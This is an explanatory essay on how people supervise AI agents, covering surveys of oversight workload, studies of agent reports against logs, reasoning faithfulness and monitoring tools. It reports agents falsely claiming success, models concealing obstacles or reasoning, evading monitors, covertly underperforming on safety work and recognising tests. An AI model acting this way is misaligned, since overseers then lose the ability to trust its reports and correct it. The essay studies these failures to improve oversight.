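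In 2026, several news outlets reported that office workers spend more than six hours a week "botsitting", or looking after AI. The figure comes from a survey by the Work AI Institute of Glean, a company that sells AI software to businesses. According to Eberly's *The AI Cleanup Crew Is Getting Tired*, the institute worked with researchers from Notre Dame, Stanford and Berkeley. It surveyed 6,000 full-time workers in the United States, Britain and Australia in December 2025 and January 2026, and they reported an average of 6.4 hours.

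IT Brief UK reports that workers spend about 17 hours a week on AI. Botsitting takes up 37 percent of that time, slightly more than the 36 percent they spend using AI to complete work. But the survey defines botsitting broadly, counting time spent giving a system background information and switching between tools as well as supervising results and cleaning up mistakes. Some of this work would remain even if the AI never made an error, since explaining a job to a colleague takes time too. The survey also asked about AI at work in general, which presumably included a lot of ordinary chatbot use.

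The Miami Herald's *AI is cutting hours of office work* reports that AI saved these workers roughly 11 hours a week. If they had not already subtracted the time they spent botsitting, the real saving was less than five hours. Paul Leonardi, a co-author of the survey, said that most people don't realise how much time they put into the tools to get the savings they report, which suggests that these workers had not subtracted it.

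Anthropic's staff use agents much more heavily. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the agents working interactively with employees put in six hours for every hour an employee worked, and describes human attention as the bottleneck. According to *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), agents spent 80 percent of the elapsed time in sessions waiting for a person.

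That sounds like a severe shortage of attention, but an agent that waits overnight may cost almost nothing. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, notes that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. Its estimates of how long a person would need to read everything their agents write are more telling:

| Department | Hours needed to read one week's output |
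|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 |
| Engineering and research | 424 |

An engineer reading for 40 hours at the assumed speed of 250 words a minute would get through less than a tenth of the agents' output. Engineers at this level of use can't review everything and have to depend on samples, tests and summaries.

Agents also do little to help people decide what to look at first. Hochstein quotes an engineer who compared agents to children who announce an unopened juice box as urgently as a cut finger. An operator in that position has the same problem as one who gets too many false alarms, and may start to treat serious alerts as minor ones.

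Staff increasingly respond by using agents to manage other agents, which the study calls "meta-work". One agent may sort the requests for attention that others send, or review another's output. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that such work rose from 10 percent of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22 percent in spring 2026, and reached 29 percent in the infrastructure teams. People are therefore delegating part of the supervision itself, and they have to trust the judgement of the agent that does it. The figures are shares of sessions, so they don't measure how much of the working day goes into supervision.

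### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". In their account, someone who delegates a task wants to get it done, but must also approve the agent's actions, judge its output and foresee what might go wrong, with more material to review than anyone can read. Overloaded users fall back on habit and shortcuts. As they do less of the work themselves, they lose the skill and judgement that supervision requires, as Bainbridge predicted for automation in general.

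Companies use people's feedback to improve their models. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, and a company treats those approvals as evidence of success, training may favour agents whose work is easy to approve. Users would then have even less reason to think before approving, and their feedback would get worse.

There is good evidence for the early steps. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would do what its plan said and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Anthropic's experiment with planted commands provides quantitative evidence for the same point.

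The evidence cited for lasting loss of skill comes mostly from research on other uses of AI. In one cited study, people who wrote essays with a language model showed weaker connectivity between brain regions. But they had handed over the writing and were not supervising an agent, and weaker connectivity during an easier task does not necessarily mean they had lost any ability. The doctors who found fewer precancerous growths without their AI are a closer parallel, but they used it as a detection aid. Anthropic's testers did get worse as sessions went on, but they might have recovered after a night's sleep.

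The training loop is an inference. Mitchell and colleagues call it a potential loop and don't identify an agent that got worse in this way. It is credible because, as they note, people already prefer and trust models that flatter them, and training on such preferences rewards flattery. Whether it happens depends on how much companies check approvals against other evidence before training on them.

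Some evidence suggests that supervisors do not simply become more passive with practice. Experienced Claude Code users interrupted more often than beginners, and participants who had encountered a failure expected it to be easier to notice. However, neither result measures how many errors people catch.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user is supposed to authorise as they happen. They also argue that agents change too quickly for people to keep up. The first reply is stronger, because rapid change makes old experience less useful but may also leave fewer errors to catch.

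It is also unclear how much a loss of skill would matter. In a separate study of Claude sessions, Anthropic found that sessions succeed more often when the user knows the subject, but that experts do only modestly better than intermediate users. An expert who lost a little skill might therefore do nearly as well as before. But the study judged success on evidence such as passing tests, and relying on passing tests is one of the shortcuts that worry Mitchell and colleagues.

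The claim that people supervise agents badly is well supported. The claim that supervising makes people worse at it over time still needs a direct test, in which researchers plant errors for the same supervisors to catch before and after several months of the work.

### More output with no visible fall in quality

If supervision were failing badly, heavier use of agents should noticeably lower the quality of work. Anthropic's staff study offers some evidence on this. According to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*, the study compared 192 engineers who adopted coding agents with 74 who did not, and the adopters' code output rose sharply. Across the company, code changes per engineer rose about fivefold between December 2025 and May 2026.

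Infobae's *Anthropic redujo a la mitad la contratación de empleados jóvenes* (2026) reports that Anthropic saw no sign of falling code quality, though it cautioned that more code doesn't guarantee better code. This counts against the view that heavier use of AI must mean worse code, but an outside study would be more convincing, because Anthropic sells the agents.

A company can track quality by its revert rate, the share of accepted code changes that it later undoes. But if the rate stays at 2 percent while the number of changes doubles, the company has twice as many bad changes to deal with. Pressure to produce more can also distort the rate, because a developer told to double their output can split one large change into two small ones, which are easier to review and less likely to need reverting. The rate doesn't measure how much attention developers give to supervision either, and they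 may be keeping it steady by reviewing code all evening.

The most serious weakness of the revert rate is that people revert only the faults they notice, and often repair those with a new change instead. Suppose that 4 in every 100 accepted changes are faulty, and staff find and revert half of them. The revert rate is 2 percent, and two faults per 100 changes stay hidden. Now suppose that with heavier use of AI, the company accepts 200 changes in the time it used to accept 100, the faulty share rises to 6 in 100, and hurried staff find and revert only a third of the faults. The revert rate is still 2 percent, but eight faults stay hidden in that time instead of two.

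## Can an agent's own report replace watching it?

When an agent produces more than anyone can read, many operators rely on the summary it writes at the end. A summary can help an operator decide what to check, but it leaves out most of what the agent did and is sometimes wrong about the rest. People who also read the log still miss many of the agent's errors.

### A display that the machine writes

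An AI agent's plan, running commentary and closing summary all come from the same model that does the work, so if the model has misunderstood something, its summary will probably repeat the misunderstanding. For example, an agent that wrongly treats a bug as fixed will report it as fixed, without intending to mislead anyone. A fuel gauge can also fail, but its reading comes from a sensor in the tank and doesn't depend on how well the autopilot is flying.

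Whenever a coding agent reads a file, edits one or runs a command, it makes a "tool call", which the software around the model logs automatically. Researchers can therefore compare the agent's account of its work with a log the agent didn't write.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compares agents' plans, actions and final reports across 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents, mostly Claude Code, on their own projects. The researchers sorted the sessions' 355,942 tool calls into six types, such as reading, writing and running commands. They used a language model to extract the steps from each plan and the claims from each report.

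Their first measure, omission, is the share of logged actions that no claim in the report refers to:

omission = 1 − (actions that a claim refers to) / (all actions in the log).

For the second, recoverability, a language model saw only the report and listed the types of action it implied. The researchers scored that list against the log:

recoverability = 2 × (matching actions) / (actions in the list + actions in the log).

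A score of 1 means the list has the right number of actions of each type. The score does not depend on which files the agent touched.

Average omission was 0.906, so the reports mentioned about one action in eleven. Average recoverability was 0.20, which Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe as recovering about a fifth of the log.

Both figures mostly reflect how short the reports are. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. Each claim could match only one action, even a claim like "I updated all twelve test files", so a four-claim report on 59 actions could cover at most 7 percent of them. Recoverability is similarly limited, since a perfectly accurate list of four of the 59 actions would score only 0.13.

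Omissions in an agent's report are also a weak sign that its work needs checking. The omission rate was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code. The difference was statistically significant but far too small to help an operator choose which sessions to inspect.

### Reports that follow the plan

An agent might also report what it planned to do instead of what it did. To test this, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich calculated how much of each report's sequence of steps fitted the plan, and subtracted how much of it fitted the log. A positive difference means the report is closer to the plan than to the log. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads two files and edits one, but reports that it made the edit and ran the tests. Both reported steps fit the plan but only one fits the log, so the difference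 is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

Across the 2,327 sessions with all three records, the index had a median of zero, and 39 percent of reports were closer to the plan. The index tended to be higher when the agent's actions departed further from its plan, with a correlation of 0.55.

Some of that correlation comes from how the index is calculated. If an agent carries out every planned step in order, any sequence of steps that fits the plan must also fit the log, so the index can't be positive. The more steps the agent drops, the higher the index can go. Controlling for the lengths of the plan, log and report barely changed the result, but it doesn't remove this effect. Matching each plan and log with a report from an unrelated session would show how much drift appears by chance.

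An agent should change its plan if it finds the bug in an unexpected file. Agents abandoned 28 percent of their planned steps on average, and developers were no more likely to change the code afterwards when agents strayed further from their plans. Such departures are a problem for the operator only if the agent's report doesn't disclose them.

### How often are reports false?

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure how many claims the log didn't support. Simple rules, such as searching the log for a file name, settled some claims, and a language model judged most of the others. When the researchers checked 99 of the model's verdicts by hand, they found support for 36 percent of the claims, while the model had found support for 67 percent. The two agreed on 56 percent of the claims, which gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.185 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

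The researchers therefore drew no conclusions from the model's overall figure of 35 percent unsupported claims, though they regard it as a lower bound because the model was lenient. The hand-checked figure can't replace it because they chose the 99 claims to cover each kind of verdict, not to represent all reports. The omission figure also relies on some of the model's matches, and leniency there would make reports look more complete than they were.

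This failure is a warning to anyone who uses one agent to check another's reports. The checker was a small model from 2025. A stronger one might do better, but its verdicts would need the same test against human judgement.

In one hand-checked example, an agent reported that all tests passed when it had searched the test files but never run them. In another, an agent reported pushing its changes to the shared copy of the project, but its log contained no such command. An operator could catch either unsupported claim by searching the log for one command, without reading the rest.

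In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 20,574 sessions for cases where a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. They found 16,118. In about 23 percent of these, the developer had noticed an inaccurate report, most often a premature claim of success. Only breaking an explicit instruction (38 percent) and misreading the developer's intent (27 percent) were more common. These figures fit the complaints on Reddit about false completion claims, but they aren't independent of Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's study, because 5,785 of the sessions come from the same public collection.

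Between February 2025 and April 2026, developers objected less often overall, but the share of objections that concerned inaccurate reports rose. This was at least partly because command-line sessions became a larger part of the data, and inaccurate reports were more common with agents that run from the command line than with agents built into a code editor. Within each group, the rise was not statistically significant.

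The sessions can't show how many false reports developers believed. In nearly half the cases of inaccurate reporting, the conversation didn't show why the agent got it wrong.

### Which omissions matter?

A report that listed every action would be as long as the log, so a useful one has to leave things out. Sheridan's reasoning about the value of a look implies that a detail is worth including only if it could change what the operator does next, so the report can usually omit forty routine file reads but not a deleted test.

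Suppose two agents each take 60 actions, including deleting a test and running a command that overwrites a colleague's work. One reports five ordinary edits, and the other reports three edits, the deletion and the overwriting. Both reports have an omission score of 0.92, but only the second would make the operator act. Commands that looked irreversible made up 0.3 percent of the tool calls in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's data, so a report could mention all of them and still omit nearly all of an agent's actions.

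Operators also need to know which obstacles the agent did not overcome. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tests of whether models conceal or misrepresent such obstacles. In separate audits, the company found models that made up replacement records without telling the user. Its GPT-6.2 models, released in November 2026, were more likely than the earlier GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles from their reports, according to the company's safety documentation, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

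More capable agents don't necessarily write more reliable reports. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after finding that it was better at complex tasks but less reliable at explaining what it had done, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

In a hypothetical example, an agent fails at 10 of 100 tasks and admits six of the failures. Four of the 94 tasks it reports as successful are therefore failures, or 4.3 percent. A second agent fails at only five of 100 tasks but admits just one failure, so four of its 99 reported successes are failures, or 4.0 percent. The second agent fails half as often, but an operator has almost as much reason to check the work it reports as successful.

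### Can people find the errors in a log?

An operator who needs more than the summary can read the log. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies that tested this, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The participants used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system in which an agent operates a web browser and shows its plan, actions and screenshots.

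In the first study, participants gave the agent several jobs at once. One was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the child's price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, and none of them reached the right answer. Another participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, though the cart held only two.

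The second study compared ways of summarising a finished job. Participants spotted 39 percent of the wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65 percent when shown a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The comparison is rough because each design came with different tasks. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's steps had seemed reasonable, which may explain why the flowchart did badly. A sensible plan can still go wrong at one step, for example when the agent visits the right page but reads the wrong price.

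For the third study, the researchers linked the checklist to the log and screenshots. Each participant judged four answers with the ordinary log and four with the new interface, and half of the answers were wrong. The counts in the table are calculated from the study's averages.

| | Ordinary log | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
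| Average time when people caught a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when people accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People caught errors faster with the new interface, but they didn't catch more of them. The two extra correct judgements came from people accepting right answers they would otherwise have rejected. People also became more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. That result is based on 11 judgements in each condition, so the true effect could be anywhere from negligible to very large.

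The researchers filled in the checklist by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met got a green tick, which probably contributed to the false confidence. The hourly position checks on the *Royal Majesty* had the same flaw.

*HANSEL* (2026) presents a tool that picks out evidence from a web agent's work so people can check its answer. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants reached the right one 68 percent of the time with the tool and 61 percent without it. When the agent was right, the figures were 96 and 89 percent. The overall improvement was not statistically significant.

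Supervision is likely to be worse in everyday use than in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' last study. Participants could use the web, and many did the task again themselves. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in ordinary use. Participants also knew they were supposed to look for errors, whereas an operator whose agent is usually right has less reason to look.

### Does stated reasoning show what drove a decision?

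Many models write out their reasoning, in text often called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. An operator who reads it may hope to learn why the agent did something as well as what it did. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines faithfulness as how closely the written steps match the process that produces the answer.

Researchers can't directly observe how a model reaches its answer, so they look for inconsistencies. They might ask whether one river is longer than another, then swap the rivers and ask again. If the model answers yes both times and gives a different argument each time, at least one argument can't be the real reason for its answer. In 2025, models trained to reason at length generally did better on such tests, but they still did not always give their real reasons.

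Another test, which *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews, adds a hint to the question, such as a remark that a professor favours answer B. Suppose a model switches to B on 40 of 100 questions when given the hint, and would have switched on only five of those without it. If the model mentions the hint in ten of the 40 cases, its reasoning omits what changed the answer in at least 25. Researchers have repeatedly found such omissions. A coding agent could similarly copy the expected result from a test file and then write a derivation that makes it look as if the agent had worked the result out.

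Models sometimes keep writing out reasoning long after settling on an answer. An operator who reads that text as deliberation will overestimate how carefully the model considered the alternatives.

For supervision, it matters more that a model's text reveals problems than that it fully explains the model's reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) discusses how well text reveals problems, a property called monitorability, and notes that a model can appear faithful but be hard to monitor because it omits key factors. For example, an agent might accurately describe its coding style but leave out that it removed a check. Writing "I'll remove this check because it blocks the build" would give the operator the warning they need, even if the agent didn't mention other influences.

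*Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites research finding that a model's written reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer. This should help with long, difficult tasks, which operators most want to leave unsupervised. But newer models have less need to write out their reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without doing so. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

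Bensinger (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* that OpenAI cautioned that Astra was more likely to intentionally conceal or disguise its reasoning. It could not yet do this consistently on more complicated problems. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading monitoring of its reasoning. Testing whether a model can hide its reasoning doesn't show how often it does so at work, but the ability makes an innocent-looking chain of thought weaker evidence that nothing is wrong. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6 Astra sometimes did poor work on safety research without disclosing it, usually with no obvious decision to do so in its written reasoning.

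### Translating a model's internal activity

Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes between reading its input and producing its output. These contain information that the model never writes down, but people can't read them directly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's method for translating activations into text.

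The method uses two copies of the model under study. The first learns to turn an activation *h* into a written description. The second learns to reconstruct the activation from that description alone, producing *ĥ*. Training rewards the pair for making *ĥ* as close to *h* as possible. Leaving out important information makes the activation harder to reconstruct, so descriptions should become more informative as training continues, and Anthropic's measurements suggest that they do.

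Nothing in this training directly rewards descriptions for being true or easy to understand. A false statement can survive if it helps the second copy rebuild the activation. Researchers writing on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread give the example of a text about a historical dynasty, where the description might name a king the text never mentions. The general theme is usually right even when such details are wrong. Statements that recur in the descriptions of several neighbouring points in the text are more likely to be true.

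The style of the translations can also mislead. Dubach (2026), in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, points out that training started from examples in which another Claude model imagined what a model's thoughts might sound like. The translations read like an inner monologue partly because those examples did, so their fluency is not evidence that the model thinks in sentences.

The translations have nevertheless revealed things that written reasoning did not. While auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, Anthropic used them to find cases where the model had apparently recognised a test without mentioning it. The researchers supported these findings with other methods, such as changing the prompt. According to Dubach, the translations showed signs of this recognition in 26 percent of transcripts from a standard coding test, but in less than 1 percent of ordinary conversations. A model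 may therefore behave well in a test because it recognises the test, and an operator couldn't learn this from the model's report.

Anthropic also tested whether AI investigators could discover what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. Dubach reports that investigators with the translations succeeded four to five times as often as those using the comparison methods, but still only 12 to 15 percent of the time.

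By December 2026, Anthropic was running monitors based on such tools on models in use. Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They can flag a session for a person to examine, but a session they don't flag may still contain a problem. Most operators also can't run them, because the method needs access to the model's activations, which companies generally don't give to people who use their agents over the internet.

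## What lets a supervisor safely stop watching?

An operator can safely look away if something else will catch an error in time, or if errors can do little harm. The machine might call for help, work within limits, deliver results that people can check, or stop at planned points for a decision. Many systems combine these arrangements, each of which relies on a different assumption. Some researchers would rather keep supervisors alert than let them look away.

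### The machine calls for help

Robotaxi companies employ staff who help their cars from a distance. Future Transport News distinguishes three forms of this work. In remote monitoring, staff watch the cars continuously. In remote assistance, they respond when a car requests guidance. In remote driving, a person takes over the steering or brakes. Waymo uses remote assistance. A car at a blocked junction might send a request to confirm whether an object is an obstacle or where to drive next, and staff don't have to watch it between requests.

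A supervisor can safely stop watching only if the car recognises that it needs help, its request reaches someone who is free to answer, and it can wait safely. A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 made these conditions harder to meet. Waymo's cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes ask a person to confirm. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day but sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and delayed cars added to the congestion. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He blamed an "operational management failure" and said Waymo should have suspended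 the service earlier.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that six people assist 500 robotaxis, each request takes a minute, and each car needs help about once every two hours. About four requests arrive per minute, and the staff can handle six. Now suppose a power cut makes each car need help after every ten minutes of driving. The staff can still handle only six requests a minute, so each car gets help about once every 83 minutes and spends about 72 of them waiting. A fan-out based on ordinary conditions is therefore far too high when every car has the same problem.

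Robotaxis that stop can also trap each other. Stanford CIS points out that clearing a jam may mean moving particular cars first, which is hard if remote staff treat each car as a separate case. Waymo said it would improve how its software handles power cuts, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025).

AI agents can call for help too. Microsoft lets companies name a person for its computer-using agent to contact when it needs confirmation or more information. The designer has to set a threshold for how uncertain an agent must be before it calls. A lower threshold misses fewer problems but produces more needless calls. Suppose an agent would otherwise make ten serious mistakes in a month. With a high threshold, it makes 20 calls that cover eight of the mistakes, and an alert operator catches about seven. With a low threshold, it makes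 200 calls that cover all ten, but a tired operator catches only five. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), which models reviewers who tire, likewise concludes that passing too many decisions to a person can make an agent less safe.

No threshold helps with a problem that the machine doesn't recognise, as with the autopilot of the *Royal Majesty*.

Ship operators usually have more time to respond. Porathe, in *Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships*, proposes a display for an operator on shore who looks after several uncrewed ships and must suddenly deal with one. When the ship's software raises an alarm, a window opens with the information needed for the next one to ten minutes. It shows the situation, the software's interpretation and plan, and simple controls for overriding that plan. A timer counts down to when the software will act by itself. In a related design for a small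 ferry, a solid green line shows the ferry's planned path behind a boat approaching from the right. Dashed lines show the alternatives, coloured by whether they comply with the collision rules, and the operator can click one to choose it.

The software always has a plan and may already be carrying it out when the window opens. Porathe wants to avoid a repeat of the 2009 Air France crash, which killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the automation suddenly handed control to pilots who could not make sense of their displays. A ship that gets no answer from its operator would instead do whatever is least risky. It might hold its course in mid-ocean, or leave the shipping lane and anchor in the English Channel.

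Porathe acknowledges that no window will open if the software hasn't detected the problem, and that a wrong diagnosis will fill the window with irrelevant information. The proposal also includes a copy of the ship's software on shore, which would predict the ship's movements during short losses of contact. But the copy would use the same data as the original, so it would probably repeat any errors in the original's output. Porathe developed these ideas in 2021 without testing them on operators, so we don't know how quickly someone could understand a ship's situation from such a window.

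### The machine works within limits

An operator can limit the damage that errors do instead of catching every one. A developer might give an agent a copy of a database to work on, or a password that lets it read customer records but not change them. An agent that answers email might write drafts for a person to send. The operator of an underwater vehicle can set a maximum depth and a time at which it must surface.

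Something other than the agent has to enforce these limits. Telling an agent to leave the customer database alone isn't enough, because ignoring explicit instructions was among the most common failures in the Reddit posts that Mittal and colleagues collected. An agent without the password can't change the database even if it misunderstands the instruction.

Reversible errors do little harm only if someone notices them while they can still be undone. Suppose an agent corrupts some customers' addresses and the company keeps backups for 30 days. The company can easily restore the addresses in the first month but may be unable to after that. Restoring them also won't recover parcels already sent to the wrong address.

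An agent can stop and ask before taking any action that nobody can undo. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends deciding explicitly how to supervise each kind of consequential action, such as transferring money, deleting data, changing permissions and sending messages to outsiders. Irreversible actions are probably rare. Anthropic estimates that they make up 0.8 percent of agents' actions. If that rate held for an agent that takes 500 actions a day, the agent would ask about four times a day, few enough for a person to read each request properly.

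An agent has to request approval before it acts. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) observes that an agent that asks after doing something irreversible is only notifying the person, who has no control. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) adds that the person needs an independent basis for judging the request and the power to stop the action. An operator who sees only the agent's assurance that a payment is correct lacks that basis. Showing the invoice next to the payment would provide it.

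It is hard to write rules that cover everything an agent might do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment in which an assistant attempted 11 actions that were necessary for its job and seven that went too far. Some actions fell outside all four categories of the permission policy, including one as ordinary as correcting the time of an existing calendar event. The designer must either let the agent take such actions by default, which risks harm, or make it ask first, which brings back the interruptions.

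Operators also choose limits partly by guesswork. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), one software practitioner was comfortable with an agent running tests inside its working directory, while another described a "hope for the best" approach. About 70 percent of the survey's respondents paid more attention when the work was important or risky, and a quarter felt their attention was limited or had declined over time. Mittal and colleagues found that people who had only imagined a failure were more likely to suggest changing an agent's permissions than people who had experienced one. Those who had experienced a failure may have learned that permissions would not have prevented it, or that strict permissions are a nuisance.

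The case for limits rests more on logic than on experiments, since an agent that cannot delete a file will not delete it. But people may remove a limit that interrupts them all day before it can prevent the rare accident it was meant for. Most Claude Code users have at some point waived some approvals, and the blogger Changkun Ou reports that some people injected code into Claude's desktop app to get around its confirmation requests.

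### People check the result

An operator can stop watching the work and check only the result if the check can reveal errors and those errors do no harm until someone uses the result. This suits software, which developers can test before release, but not driving, where a mistake does harm immediately.

Automatic tests often can't make it safe for a supervisor to stop watching. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people with at least basic Python skills each completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the supplied checks in two, and contained a defect that the checks missed in the other two. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functionality, and they could read the code, run their own examples or question the agent.

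They fixed the hidden defect in only 28 of the 71 tasks with a usable result. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They noticed defects readily when the checks failed, but they seem to have taken a passing test as a sign that they could stop looking, even though the researchers had warned them not to.

Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairs, so the difference doesn't prove that slower checking is better. Skill probably helped, since the seven advanced programmers fixed 57 percent of the hidden defects and the six beginners fixed 17 percent. Participants with more experience with AI agents did no better than the rest.

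A machine-checked proof can cover far more than a set of tests. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had written such proofs for 123 open-source software libraries. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* describes how Claude started from the libraries' existing fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude then turned these tests into precise mathematical statements and proved that 239 entry points would not crash under stated conditions. A separate program, Rocq, checked every proof. When Claude found a bug, it could repair the code and prove the repaired version.

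A proof covers every input that meets its conditions, while a fuzz test covers only a sample. One of the bugs, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than two gigabytes of memory, a combination that an ordinary test would be unlikely to include.

Proofs also remove much of the need to trust the agent. Rocq accepts a proof only if each step follows from the previous ones, so it doesn't matter whether Claude was careless or confused while writing it. Nobody has to watch the work or read the agent's summary. Experts used to need years for proofs on this scale. According to Anthropic, verifying the seL4 operating-system kernel took 20 person-years.

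A proof covers only the property that someone has stated. If a developer asks an agent for a program that sorts a list, and the agent proves that the output is always in order, the program could still return an empty list every time. The developer also has to require that the output contain exactly the same items as the input. Similarly, Claude's proofs that certain programs will not crash do not show that their output is correct, since an image decoder could turn every photograph upside down without crashing.

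The proofs also depend on assumptions about the computer. They apply to single-threaded programs for one type of processor, RISC-V, in a simplified model of the Linux operating system. For another set of RISC-V proofs, the Ethereum Foundation lists what people must still trust, including the theorem statements, the assumptions and the tools that translate the code for the proof checker. Such trust can be misplaced. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports a memory error found during testing of a compression program verified in Lean, another proof system. The error was in Lean's runtime, the software that the program runs on, which the proof did not cover.

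When a program comes with a proof that it satisfies a certain statement, the operator can check the statement instead of the program, which is usually much longer. For an underwater vehicle, a proof could show that the planning software never chooses a route through a prohibited area on its chart. Someone would still have to make sure that the chart was right.

### People supervise at planned checkpoints

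Developers do much of their supervising before an agent starts. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. These developers set controls in advance and planned the work with the agent, and they also monitored it and reviewed the result. Approving a plan is an attractive checkpoint because it takes a few minutes and comes before anything has gone wrong. It works if people can recognise a bad plan and the agent carries out a good one correctly.

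In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) tested both conditions with 248 people and an assistant that handled six simulated everyday tasks, such as paying a credit-card bill or booking a trip. Some participants could edit the assistant's plan, some could correct each action as the assistant carried it out, some could do both, and the rest could do neither. Three of the six original plans had flaws. The table shows how often the final result was correct, on average and in three of the tasks.

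| What people could change | All six tasks | Plan merged two transactions into one step | Plan was good | Plan was good, but the assistant tended to pick the wrong itinerary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% | 0% | 95% | 6% |
| Each action | 53% | 0% | 89% | 23% |
| The plan | 47% | 10% | 75% | 3% |
| The plan and each action | 56% | 13% | 82% | 22% |

Editing the plan helped a few people separate the merged transactions, but it also let people spoil a good plan. It didn't help with the wrong itinerary, because the plan said only to choose one and the mistake came later. Correcting individual actions did help with the itinerary, but more than three quarters of the people who could do this still got the wrong result. The differences between the overall averages were not significant, and people who were more involved reported a heavier mental load.

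In a study by He and colleagues, participants mostly failed to recognise an AI assistant's bad plans. The researchers asked them whether they trusted each plan and compared their answers with its quality. At least 75 percent of every group judged the three good plans correctly, but no group did better than 27 percent on the three flawed ones. This pattern would appear if people trusted nearly every plan. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models, so its plans are a poor guide to how often agents go wrong today. Flaws in a better model's plans may be even harder to see.

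In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of supervising an agent that operated live websites. The 48 participants encountered fewer problematic actions under plan-based strategies, but these strategies did much less to improve their ability to correct the ones they saw.

Suppose an agent does something problematic in 40 of 100 tasks and its user corrects a quarter of those actions, leaving 30 problems. If agreeing on a plan first reduces the problems to 20 and the user still corrects a quarter, only 15 remain. The plan halves the remaining problems even though the user is no better at correcting them. But a user who expects to catch whatever the plan doesn't prevent will still miss three in four of those problems.

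Chen, Zhang and colleagues also found that people's interventions depended on whether they could tell that a risky moment required a decision. This supports putting checkpoints where a choice matters rather than at regular intervals. Finding an error halfway through a task also leaves less work to redo than finding it at the end. Ou reports an experiment in which well-placed confirmation requests during a task cut completion time by about 13.5 percent compared with a single request at the end, and 81 percent of participants preferred them.

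### Keeping supervisors engaged

Mitchell and colleagues accept some of these arrangements, including limits and automatic checks, but doubt that they are enough. They want developers and employers to protect people's ability to supervise, in three main ways:

- **Deliberate pauses.** Operators record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as "what evidence would change your mind?" before approving something important.
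- **Rotation and rest.** Operators take enforced breaks, switch between tasks and share long jobs in shifts.
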